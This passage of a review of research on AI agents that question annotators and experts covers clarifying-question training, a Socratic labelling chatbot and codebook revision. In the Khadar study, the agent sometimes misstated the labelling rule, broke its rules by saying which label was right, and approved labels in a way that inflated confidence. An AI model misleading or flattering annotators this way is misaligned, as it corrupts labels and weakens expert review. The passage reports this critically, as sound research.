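Hypothetical variants, in which the agent changes only one detail of the item, may be better suited to finding that rule, but none of the studies here compared them with other forms of question. If the annotator would keep "yes" for a holiday flat, the type of home probably doesn't matter to them. If they would switch to "no", the codebook needs to specify which homes count. The most similar questions are some of the six that He and colleagues' system asks about each label. The six cover the label's core meaning, what must be present, what to exclude, where a neighbouring label begins, how far the label extends, and what to do with borderline cases.

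An agent should ask only one thing in each question. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks with missing details, found that the most common fault was combining several questions into one. If an agent asks, "Does only a main home count, and must the text say how long the person stayed?" and the expert says no, the agent can't tell which part they reject.

### When to stop

Under Dong and colleagues' rule, the agent stops when no further question would help enough to justify asking it. Because the agent looks only one question ahead, it can stop too early. For example, asking an expert whether the project follows the official guidelines or its own might not change any label, but the answer could determine which follow-up question would. The agent would assign no value to the first question, so it would never reach the second. Planning several questions ahead would solve this, but the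 agent would have to imagine many more answers, each of which could be wrong.

### Training models to ask

The methods above calculate a question's value each time. A developer can instead train a model to ask good questions. Ordinary training on human preferences can discourage questions, though. When raters compare single replies, a direct answer looks more helpful than a question because they never see what the question would have led to.

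One way to train an agent to ask good questions is to judge each question by the turns that follow it. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), simulated users who mean different things by the same request reply to the agent's question, and training favours questions whose replies lead to the right answer for each user. This produced better answers than judging the question alone. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates more of the conversation and rewards a mixture of task success, efficiency and engagement. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards questions for the information gained from the reply.

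Knowing when to ask and knowing what to ask are separate skills, and Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward them separately in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* Their example is a user who asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. To score a question, they compare how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply:

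reward = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, before scaling. These probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, so the standard stays the same throughout training. The other reward is for timing. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing for not asking about a clear query.

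On questions about financial tables, Li and colleagues compared the trained model with other ways of using the same base model:

| Method | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt that always asks first | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 33% | 41% |
| Training on examples only | 0% | 0% |
| Training with both rewards | 87% | 26% |

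The last row shows a large improvement, but the model would still ask many needless questions. Only about 16% of queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates, about 61% of the conversations in which the model asks something would concern a clear query. An annotation project in which most items are clear would have the same problem, so it makes sense to filter the items first.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested a trained model with real people in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. To train it, they removed some of the details from detailed descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering them by asking a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the missing details, compared with 28% before training. Both versions recovered about 14% without asking questions, so training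 had improved the model's questions but not its ability to guess.

Then 76 people each tried to reproduce six pictures with the help of the trained or untrained model. They could stop answering whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per picture on average and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained model. The trained model's pictures were also slightly closer to the originals. However, its questions were about 21 words longer, the answers were about 17 words longer, and fewer of the questions were yes-or-no. People may therefore prefer a few substantial questions to many small ones, although the study did not measure how tiring people found the questions.

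The trained models were worse at judging when to stop asking. In the simulated tests, the share of missing details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower when they could choose how many questions to ask than when they had to ask one per missing detail. This may be because the researchers trained them with the number of questions fixed in advance.

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to take into account a penalty for asking questions. Its reward was accuracy, on a 100-point scale, minus a stated penalty for each question and each word of the final answer. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking and in 18% when the penalty was 20 points per question. An annotation project could set a lower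 penalty for asking about a rule that affects thousands of labels than for asking about a single item.

All of these training methods rely on simulated users who know the right answer. Even the people in the picture experiment could look at the picture they were trying to reproduce. Annotators often have no answer in mind and may never have thought about the rule. Such training does little to teach a model that a question can be unanswerable, or that an annotator may form an opinion only after being asked.

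### Too seldom or too often?

Models can ask too rarely or too often, and much depends on what developers tell them to do. In *Why Don't You Know?*, five models almost never asked for clarification of ambiguous questions when they weren't instructed to. Prompting can make a model ask more often, but not necessarily about the queries that need it. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the model that could choose whether to ask did so more often for clear queries than for ambiguous ones.

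*LHAW* found that some models tend to ask too much and others too little. A language model judged the trials in which the agent asked at least one question. It found excessive questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's trials, while Google's Gemini models more often asked too little, in 31% of theirs. Asking too little was also associated with failure. It occurred in 26% of all trials with questions, but in 48% of those where the agent failed the task. These figures leave out trials with no questions, so they understate how often agents ask too little.

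Stating a penalty for asking does not reliably help either. When Berant and colleagues raised the penalty per question from 0 to 20 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from asking in 24% of cases to asking in 50%. The newer Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, going from 34% to 22%. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports that training against a checklist of missing details improved both the questions and the final answers, but Li and colleagues object that writing a checklist for every example takes too much work.

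Newer models may behave differently. A project can test its own agent by having people review a random sample of items, including those the agent did not ask about. If many of the items it did not ask about are ambiguous, the agent asks too little. If most answers to the agent's questions leave the label and the codebook unchanged, it probably asks too much.

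## Does questioning an annotator make a single label more accurate?

Questioning an annotator may make a single label more accurate, but only one published study appears to have tested this on annotation with gold labels, and its design leaves the question open. Khadar and colleagues had an agent question 133 people about labels they had just given. On the "lived in" and "died in" task, the share of correct labels rose from 53.5% to 64.8%. Some of that rise could have come from people looking at the item again, and some from the agent nudging them towards one of the two answers.

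### How the agent worked

Khadar and colleagues took their tasks and data from Schaekermann and colleagues' 2018 experiment to compare an agent with human discussion partners. The items were 40 product reviews to check for sarcasm and 40 sentences to check for "lived in" or "died in". Participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Each labelled one review and one sentence and rated how sure they were, then discussed each label with the agent in a separate chat. After sending at least two messages, they could label the item again, this time with "not sure" as a third option.

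The agent ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Its method was Socratic, which means that it was supposed to test people's reasoning with questions and leave the conclusion to them. The researchers' prompt had five steps:

1. The annotator makes a claim based on their label.
2. The agent asks about logical errors or ambiguities, one question at a time, and may bring up counter-examples.
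3. The annotator answers.
4. If the agent notices an inconsistency, it asks the annotator to adjust the claim, and the process starts again.
5. If the reasoning is sound, the agent encourages the annotator to go on and relabel the item.

The prompt also instructed the agent to admit its errors, respect opinions it does not share, make the discussion enjoyable and aim for understanding. Other rules took priority over all of these instructions: the agent had to keep to three sentences, speak casually, draw no conclusions of its own about the data, and give no outside information. The ban on outside information matters because a model may have learned in training where Litvinenko lived.

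In one conversation, a participant had labeled a review sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". The agent asked whether the label would change if the title were "Didn't Like This At All". The participant replied, "I wouldn't even think it was being sarcastic". So the label depended on the title's wordplay and not on the reviewer's dislike of the product. Knowing this is useful for anyone writing a codebook.

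In another, less neutral conversation, a participant thought a review was straightforward, and the agent asked whether any part of it could be read as sarcastic. The participant found such a part and changed the label. The question contained no opinion, but because of it the participant looked only for evidence of sarcasm.

### What changed after the conversations

Participants switched between the two relation labels in 24% of cases, compared with 8% in the 2018 data. For sarcasm, they switched in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in 2018, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sarcasm reviews have no gold labels, so there is no way to tell whether switching made the labels more accurate.

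Accuracy figures are available for 21 relation sentences, which participants labelled 71 times in all. Accuracy on these sentences rose by 11.3 percentage points, compared with only 1.7 points in the 2018 data (from 47.2% to 48.9%).

Khadar and colleagues argue that the agent got people to reason. Participants wrote longer messages than the 2018 workers wrote to one another (105 characters on average, against 75), and most sent well over the required two messages. The most common type of message gave a piece of evidence and explained how it supported the label. For example, one participant argued that "brought up" in Los Angeles is almost the same as "lived in", and the agent restated the argument and accepted it. This is consistent with the official guidelines, which accept "grew up". The researchers also report that the agent usually corrected misunderstandings when the rules of the task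 came up.

People seem to have liked the conversations. Beforehand, they expected discussion to help with 48% of the labels, and afterwards they said it had helped with 68%. They reported little frustration, but they had only two items to discuss, and a full day of such conversations might feel different.

### Where the extra correct labels came from

Khadar and colleagues published percentages for each combination of gold label and answer. The table below shows these percentages converted back into counts. The counts and the comparisons based on them are a reanalysis, not the researchers' own work.

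| Gold label | Number of labels | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expressed | 26 | 18 | 17 |
| Not expressed | 45 | 20 | 29 |
| All | 71 | 38 | 46 |

The gain of eight labels comes entirely from sentences that do not express the relation. Someone who answered "not expressed" every time would have got 45 right, one fewer than the participants did after their conversations.

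Participants did move in that direction. Across all 40 relation sentences, 24 of the 31 switches went from "expressed" to "not expressed". This helped accuracy because most of the gold labels were "not expressed". In MicroTalk's test set, where the right answer was always "yes", the same shift would have lowered accuracy.

The agent may have caused some of the drift. Khadar and colleagues found that it sometimes told people, wrongly, that a sentence must state the relation explicitly. Some participants changed their labels because of this, and one praised the agent for clarifying that the task was about what is "directly expressed vs just implied". In another conversation, the agent broke its own rules and said that "not expressed" was the more accurate label. Such advice would turn a right answer into a wrong one for the Litvinenko sentence, but it will often lead to the right label in a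 set where 45 of 71 gold labels are "not expressed". The researchers describe these mistakes as rare but don't say how many there were.

The drift toward "not expressed" still corrected more labels than random switching would have. Participants labelled 43 cases "expressed" before the conversations and 33 afterwards. If ten of the 43 had switched at random, about six would have become right and four wrong. The net change was nine right and one wrong. If both kinds of sentence count equally, accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, whereas always answering "not expressed" would score 50%. So participants got better at telling the two kinds apart. An over-strict rule could also produce this pattern, because people would keep "expressed" for the clearest sentences and drop it for the doubtful ones. Sorting the changed labels by the argument in the transcript that led to each change might show whether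 such a rule was responsible.

The gain in accuracy could also be due to chance. Khadar and colleagues report a significance test for how often labels changed but not for the gain. If these 71 labels changed about as often as the other relation labels, about 17 of them changed, 12 or 13 to a right label and four or five to a wrong one. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 8% to 10% of the time.

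The comparison with human discussion also needs adjusting for the mix of sentences. In the 2018 data, 74% of the labels were for sentences that do not express the relation, against 63% in the newer study. The 2018 workers labeled only 32% of those sentences correctly, compared with 91% of the sentences that do express it. With the newer study's mix, their accuracy would have risen from 53.6% before discussion to 55.4% after it. The two groups would then have started level, and the agent's group would have finished about nine points ahead. This comparison still favors the agent, because the 2018 figures include labels that nobody discussed, which makes the effect of human discussion look smaller than it was.

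### Would a second look have done as much?

All 133 participants talked to the agent. No participants only reread the item or wrote down their reasons without talking to it, so the study can't separate the effect of the agent's questions from the effect of thinking again.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers answered a question and later saw it again with an earlier answer, either their own or another worker's, which they could keep or revise. Average accuracy rose from 83% to 88% in a task where they picked the line of reasoning that best explained a given answer to a mathematics problem, and from 38% to 40% in a harder task about the timing of events. Nobody had questioned these workers about their answers. However, the published averages don't separate workers who reviewed their own answers from those who saw someone else's, which gave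 them new information.

A second look does not always help, since Schaekermann and colleagues' small comparison group did not detectably improve after one. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a second look could account for between none and almost half of the 11-point gain. The MicroTalk results suggest that writing down reasons could account for more. A text box with the prompt "Why did you choose this label?" might therefore achieve much of what the agent did.

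*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied opinions rather than labels, but it has the kind of control group that is missing here. It assigned some people to discuss an issue with a chatbot for at least ten minutes, and others to reflect alone for at least ten minutes and write a note. An annotation trial could copy this design and use equal numbers of "expressed" and "not expressed" sentences, so that a drift towards either answer would not raise accuracy. If the agent improved accuracy by six points over private reflection, a trial would need roughly 1,000 labels per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate Khadar and colleagues paid, that would cost about $2,500 per group.

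### Confidence rose more than accuracy

Across both tasks combined, participants were "very sure" of 57.5% of their labels before the conversations and 85.3% afterwards. In the 2018 data, the figure rose only slightly, from 65.7% to 66.4%.

The agent's messages encouraged this. In its opening message, the agent said it wanted to make sure participants were confident about their choice. Its most common type of message approved the participant's label, and at least once it told a participant to relabel the item with "high confidence". One participant felt surer because the chatbot had understood the explanation, which suggested to them that other people would too. But a language model can follow a bad argument as easily as a good one, so its understanding is weak evidence that a label is right.

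Khadar and colleagues, who are perspectivists, see higher confidence as a benefit in itself and take it as a sign that labels came to match annotators' own views more closely. That is reasonable for sarcasm, but higher confidence is a problem in the relation task, where about a third of the labels with a known answer were still wrong. Many projects have an expert review the labels that annotators are unsure about. If a conversation makes annotators sure of nearly everything, the expert will see fewer of the wrong labels.

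Participants also disagreed about how hard the agent pushed, even though the prompt was the same. One found it "very insistent" and felt it would never accept their inference. An agent like that can talk an annotator out of a right answer. Others called it "an echo chamber" or said you could "steam roll the AI". An agent that gives in this easily leaves a wrong answer in place and makes the annotator more certain of it. Newer models follow instructions better than Claude 3 Haiku did, so they might misstate the task less often. It's less obvious that they would approve less often, since the prompt includes an instruction to encourage the annotator when the reasoning seems sound.

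### What related experiments add

The closest randomised trial comes from survey research. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,800 people to one of three versions of a survey. In one, a chatbot sorted people's written answers into categories and asked them to confirm its choice. Another version asked them to say more, and the control version had no follow-up questions. Three human coders later categorised a sample of 100 answers to each question.

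| Survey question | Respondents who confirmed the chatbot's category | Chatbot categories that coders agreed with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view of the economy | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Main occupation | 92% | 78% |

Some of the gap may come from coder error, since respondents know best what they meant. But Barari and colleagues found another sign that respondents were just saying yes. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers. If people will confirm a wrong category for their own words, an annotator's "yes" to an agent's summary of someone else's text is weak evidence that the label is right.

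Asking people to say more made their answers more specific and gave them more explanation than the control group's, but the answers were no more complete or relevant, and the average interview took six minutes instead of three. The trial did not compare the accuracy of the final categories between the two groups, so even this experiment doesn't show whether questioning people leads to better labels.

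In *ReasonScaffold* (2026), Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava tested a method without conversation. Four annotators labelled 500 utterances for sentiment, and four labelled 500 for whether they expressed an opinion. The annotators then read a model's reasoning about each utterance, with the model's label hidden, and could revise their own labels. Average agreement between annotators (kappa) rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinions. The study had no gold labels, so it could not measure whether accuracy improved, and no comparison group revised its labels without seeing the reasoning.

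The sentiment result is also hard to reconcile with Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava's report that annotators changed only 0.74% of their sentiment labels. Changes that rare can raise the raw agreement between two annotators by at most about 1.5 percentage points. For this to raise kappa by 0.22, chance agreement would have to be around 93%, which would mean that almost every utterance had the same label. Either the rise in kappa depends on a few utterances, or one of the published figures is wrong.

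Much larger gains in accuracy are possible when an AI system argues for an answer. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people judged whether news headlines with images were real, then discussed them with a persuasive AI system. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90%, but fell back to 60% on new items without the system. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), which reports a later experiment, found a 21% improvement with AI help, but people's unaided performance on new items declined by 15.3% over time. Anyone who hopes conversations will train annotators should therefore test them on items they label alone. The gains also depend on the system having the right answer, which an annotation agent often lacks when the codebook is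 unclear.

Other studies of AI-generated questions did not measure accuracy. In *Data Therapist* (2025), either an agent or a human interviewer asked experts about their datasets, and the groups questioned by the agent produced four more notes on average. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions meant to make people think critically about an AI system's suggestions lowered their trust in the system but did not significantly change how accurate they thought it was.

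### What a conversation costs

Khadar and colleagues paid each participant $5 for two labels, and the average session took 20.5 minutes. That is $2.50 and about ten minutes per label, or just under eight minutes without the final survey. At the same rate, three labels for each of 10,000 items would take 5,000 hours and cost $75,000, not counting any fees for the model. The 71 labels with known answers cost about $178 and yielded eight more correct ones, or roughly $22 per additional correct label.

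Questioning by an agent is not clearly faster than discussion between people. Schaekermann and colleagues' workers spent about six minutes per item, although they discussed only the disputed ones. The agent mainly saves the work of coordinating annotators.

The benefit could be larger than 11 points if a project takes the majority vote of several annotators. For sentences that don't express the relation, participants were right 44% of the time before the conversations, so a majority of three would be right 42% of the time. Afterward they were right 64% of the time, which would raise the majority's accuracy to 71%. These figures assume the annotators make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if all three talk to the same agent and it misstates the rule in the same way each time.

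## How do experts' answers become rules for thousands of labels?

A project can ask an expert about a few hard cases or rules instead of discussing every item with an annotator. A model then writes the expert's answers into the codebook that other models apply. A study by He and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with two experts. Accuracy rose most when the experts labelled hard cases and gave reasons. Answering questions about the rules helped less, and editing a model's draft rules barely helped.

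### Three ways to use an expert

He and colleagues started from the January 2026 version of the tutoring project's codebook, which defined every label but gave few examples for many of them. Six models from six companies used the codebook to label 6,595 tutor utterances that the experts had never seen. The researchers used vote entropy to find the utterances and labels on which the models disagreed most. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then revised the codebook with one of three kinds of help.

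For the editing method, GPT-5.6 Sol read the disputed utterances and the six models' reasons, then drafted a new entry for every label. At this stage it had no information about which side of a boundary the experts favoured. The experts then saw the old and new text side by side and could accept, reject or edit each part.

For the question method, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for recurring patterns in the disputes, such as a condition that the codebook never states, and turned them into six questions per label. A question might ask how to distinguish a tutor who explains why a rule holds from one who goes through the steps of applying it. The experts wrote their answers without seeing the transcripts or the models' votes. In the most successful version, GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to write only rules that it could trace to an answer and to name the answers behind each change.

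For the case method, the experts read disputed utterances in context, chose a label for each and explained why. The system picked ten utterances for each of 12 labels, each time adding the utterance that brought in the most rival labels not yet covered. The experts labeled blind, without seeing the models' votes or the label each utterance had been picked for. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the entries for the 24 labels the experts had used, taking new criteria only from their explanations.

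He and colleagues tested each codebook by having the same six models apply it to 4,032 other utterances with gold labels. They combined the six votes in eight ways and averaged the results.

| Codebook | Accuracy | Average time per expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial codebook | 53.4% | – |
| Model's drafts for all labels, no expert | 53.1% | – |
| Experts edit drafts for 12 labels, initial text for the rest | 52.0% | 53 minutes |
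| Experts edit drafts for 12 labels, model's drafts for the rest | 53.7% | 53 minutes |
| Experts answer questions (four versions) | 55.2% to 60.5% | 179 minutes |
| Experts label cases and give reasons | 64.9% | 169 minutes |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% | about 300 hours |

(The 300 hours are the experts' own estimate and include labelling the data as well as revising the codebook.)

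The case method raised the initial codebook's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, which is about 464 more correct labels in the test set. The two experts spent a combined 5.6 hours on it, or about 44 seconds per additional correct label. The time per additional correct label falls as the dataset grows, because the same codebook works for any number of utterances.

At 65% accuracy, about a third of the labels are still wrong, but the task is hard even for the two experts who designed it. They initially chose different labels for 336 of 825 utterances while developing the initial codebook.

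The four versions of the question method differed in what GPT-5.6 Sol received along with the experts' answers and in which labels it could revise. Accuracy was 56.2% with the answers alone, 55.2% when the model also received the raw disputes, and 58.0% when it received the patterns it had found in the disputes. Accuracy reached 60.5% when the model could also revise other labels the experts had mentioned, which raised the number of entries open to revision from 12 to 25. This version made use of the fact that experts who explain where one label ends usually say something about the label next to it.

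### Where the gains came from

He and colleagues also report results for groups of labels, using a measure called F1. It combines precision (how often the models are right when they use a label) with recall (the share of the label's true cases that they find):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Labels | Initial codebook | Best question version | Cases with reasons | Six-month codebook |
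| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten with most disagreement | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Ten with least disagreement | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Both methods helped most with the labels the models had disagreed on. But more than half of the case method's overall advantage over the question method came from the ten labels with the least disagreement, which cover most of the test utterances. One possible reason is that an expert who labels a case can choose an answer that none of the models proposed, while questions built from the models' votes may never include that answer.

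The failure of editing is harder to interpret. The editing test covered a different set of 12 labels, including the four that divided the models most and the four that divided them least. Three of the question versions also changed only 12 entries and did better, so the number of labels does not explain the result. He and colleagues suggest that a model without guidance can only guess where the experts draw a line. The experts could have corrected every bad guess, but they may not think about the cases a plausible draft gets wrong. One expert went through six labels in 26 minutes and changed 223 words.

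Approving a model's draft rules may work better when the codebook has large gaps. *Co-DETECT* (2025) describes a tool in which a model labels 500 to 1,000 texts, flags the ones it is unsure about, groups similar cases and proposes a rule for each group. The user can accept or edit the rules. On three tests with GPT-4.1, one round of new rules raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.25 for hate speech, from 0.28 to 0.30 for negative emotions, and from 0.03 to 0.33 for positive emotions. The positive-emotion codebook was so incomplete at first that the model rarely predicted emotions the codebook didn't name. Almost any sensible addition would have helped there, whereas improving the tutoring codebook required choosing between rival labels.

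### Three hours on top of six months

The experts tried the case method after spending six months on the codebook. By then they knew the data and had argued over hundreds of difficult utterances. The case method looks about a hundred times faster than ordinary codebook development, but that comparison leaves out the time the experts had already spent learning. The three hours measure only how quickly they could pass on what they had learned. A team that used this method in its first week might give less consistent labels and weaker reasons.

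The order of the tasks may also have helped. Both experts edited drafts first, then answered questions, and labelled cases last, with a week or two between tasks. Writing 36 answers about the rules could have sharpened their later judgements. One expert said their understanding had grown during the work and the quality of their responses had changed. With only two experts and one project, He and colleagues could not separate the effect of task order from that of the method.

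Once the experts had agreed on an utterance's gold label, they did not revisit it, even if they later changed the rule. A codebook that perfectly stated their final view could therefore lose points on older utterances. The six-month codebook was also written for people, but He and colleagues tested it only on models. Human annotators might do better with it than with a version that suits GPT-5.6 Sol's style of instruction.

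The experts' impressions did not predict the results well. On a scale from 1 to 7, both experts gave the question method a 7 for how much they expected it to help a model label accurately, while the case method averaged 6.5. They also gave the questions a 7 for revealing distinctions they had not considered and for mental effort. One wrote of being "amazed at how deeply the questions made me think". Such questions may therefore be useful when a team is still working out its concepts, even if labelled cases produce a better codebook.

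### Why cases may work better than questions

Experts can often recognise an example of a category without being able to say what makes it one, which *Co-DETECT* names as a main obstacle to writing codebooks. Experts who are asked to decide cases rather than explain the rule don't have to put this knowledge into words, and a model can try to work out the rule from their decisions. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes using models to infer experts' unspoken knowledge in this way.

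Experts may also have no settled rule until they meet a case that requires one. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found this among people grading the output of language models. They needed criteria to grade, but they discovered their criteria by grading, adding new ones and reinterpreting old ones as they went. Similarly, an expert asked whether a home in a city is enough for "lived in" may think of a main home and say yes. The sentence "He died in his rented holiday flat in London" would make the exception obvious.

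A rule made for particular cases may fit only those cases. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this concern about people who changed their criteria after seeing a model's output, since they may have been reacting to quirks of that output. In the tutoring study, the rules also worked on utterances from other sessions, but those sessions came from the same three tutoring services, so the rules might work less well elsewhere.

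Another, simpler explanation for the result is that the case method gave GPT-5.6 Sol real utterances with an expert's label attached, which it could copy into the codebook as examples. Some of the question versions also included real utterances, but the model had to infer each one's label from a general answer. To find out how much the examples matter, researchers could compare labels without reasons, reasons without the utterances, and both together.

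The result also does not rule out questions in general. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) reports that open-ended questions from a model can overcome many problems with written prompts and labelled examples. That work concerned personal preferences, on which the person answering is the only authority, and the model could adapt its questions to earlier replies. The tutoring experts answered a fixed list of questions with no follow-up. An agent could combine the two methods by asking for a label and a reason on a disputed case, then asking how widely the reason applies. None of these studies tested that combination.

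### Finding the boundary of a visual concept

Professional content moderators already rely on borderline cases. For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five moderators and analysed 20 definitions that moderators had written for their work. Moderators usually split a concept into parts and then look for borderline images, which they find much more intuitive than abstract reasoning. But finding such images in a large collection is slow, and ordinary similarity search tends to return images that look alike without being borderline.

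Wang and colleagues built a system, also called Agile Deliberation, to speed this up. The user starts with a short description of a concept, such as "healthy food". A model splits a compound concept, such as "before and after achievements", into simpler ones, here a before-and-after layout and an achievement. The model then suggests kinds of image that might belong to the concept, such as fresh fruit for "healthy food", and kinds that might not, such as fried fast food. The user looks at samples and decides which suggestions to keep.

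The second stage runs in rounds. A model writes search queries for doubtful cases, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise, and the system retrieves 50 to 100 images for each query. It sorts them into groups by appearance and picks the group with the highest score:

score = average usefulness so far + β √(log t / n)

Here *t* is the round number, *n* is the number of times the system has shown that group, and β sets the weight given to unfamiliar groups. A group counts as useful if it has led the user to correct the classifier or write detailed comments. The second term is large for groups the user has rarely seen, so the system does not keep showing the same kind of image.

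The system shows the user a handful of images from the chosen group that raise the same doubt. The user marks each one as in or out and explains any disagreement with the classifier. For example, the user might write that a salad has too much cream but a light drizzle would be fine. A model turns such comments into several possible new definitions. The system tries each definition on every image the user has labelled so far, keeps the one with the highest F1, and lets the user edit it.

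Nine people with no professional moderation experience tested the system. Each took part in two 90-minute sessions on different concepts. In one they used Agile Deliberation, and in the other they searched for images and wrote the definition by hand. They spent about 45 minutes on each definition and then labelled 200 test images. The concepts were healthy food and "paid to play", which covers images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Wang and colleagues compared the results with those of a classifier that had only the short description and one that had a description expanded by a model without feedback.

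| Concept and method | Short description (F1) | Model's expansion (F1) | User's definition (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

With Agile Deliberation, the user's input raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 over what a model achieved by expanding the description on its own. Most of the improvement over the short description came from narrowing the concept. For "paid to play", precision rose from 0.35 to 0.57 while recall fell from 0.80 to 0.63.

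It is much less clear whether the system beats working by hand. Each row of the table is based on four or five people. In the last row, the participants' idea of healthy food already matched the model's, which left little to improve. For "paid to play", the gain over the short description was 0.11 with Agile Deliberation and 0.08 by hand. But when Wang and colleagues gave the same paid-to-play definitions to two smaller models, the handwritten ones did better, with gains of 0.15 and 0.12, compared with 0.06 and 0.10 for Agile Deliberation. Participants did find the system less work, and all nine preferred it.

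The test labels also have a weakness, because participants assigned them after using the system for 45 minutes. If Agile Deliberation had shifted someone's definition of healthy food toward the system's, F1 would also have risen, because the classifier would have matched that person's labels better.

### What happens without the expert?

Models can find the disputed rules and write new ones, but leaving the expert out did not help in the tutoring study. Besides the 53.1% result in the main experiment, He and colleagues had tried three automatic methods on a smaller set of 586 utterances. All three lowered the initial codebook's accuracy, from 55.0% to between 48.7% and 51.5%.

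They also tried to simulate the experts' discussions. For each of the 336 utterances on which the experts had first disagreed, two copies of GPT-4o debated for up to ten rounds, each defending one expert's label. The result matched the experts' eventual decision 52% of the time. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels at random would match about 50% of the time.

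Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, isolated the problem more carefully. They studied rubrics that AI judges use to score text, using five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 5.5 first split each rubric into separate clauses, such as the individual requirements for a coherent summary, and the judges applied every clause to practice items. Han and Kim then selected the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, up to half of the clauses for each quality and never more than five. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those clauses using the disputed items and the judges' reasons, without access to any human labels.

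Almost any edit that adds detail or examples might make judges more consistent, so as a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest of the rubric.

On SummEval, a set of news summaries scored by experts, the targeted edits raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two raters. Agreement after the random edits was 0.572, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The estimated difference was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), on a scale where 1 means that judges and experts rank the summaries identically. A small gain or loss is therefore possible, but a large gain is unlikely.

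On two other benchmarks, one of medical conversations and one of chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. The medical result is weak evidence, because the edited clauses applied to only 15% of the test items. On all three benchmarks, the judges agreed slightly less with the human raters after the targeted edits than after the random edits, although each difference could be due to chance.

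Han and Kim attribute the result to the editing model not knowing which reading of a clause the human raters had in mind. Disagreement shows only that the clause has more than one reading. Suppose that five models split over whether a holiday home counts as "lived in". Under the official guidelines, it counts if the person owns it but not if they rent it. An editing model could settle the dispute with the rule "a holiday home never counts", but all five models would then agree on the wrong label for every owned home. The rule "a holiday home always counts" would also make them agree, but on the wrong label for rentals.

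Agreement between models is therefore a poor measure of whether a revision has worked, but it is easy to use it as one. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of software written entirely by AI, added a clarifying note to its codebook wherever two models often disagreed. The two models then reached a kappa of 0.81 on 512 new items, and the study takes this agreement as evidence that the boundaries between categories are consistent.

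The outcome can differ when people write the new rule. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models do the same. Their results support using model disagreement to find hard cases. In the studies where people agreed relatively well, two randomly chosen models would differ on about 8% of the texts on which all three people agreed and about 27% of the texts that split them.

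For a study of whether texts discuss an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a clearer codebook with explicit rules for what to include and exclude. Agreement among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. That rise overstates the codebook's benefit, because they had written it themselves and were relabelling the same texts. But most of the recent models, whose only guidance was the text of the new rules, also moved closer to the human labels, and several reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Two small, older models did worse with the longer codebook, so a project should check that its models can follow a more detailed rule before relying on it.

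### When a new rule causes new errors

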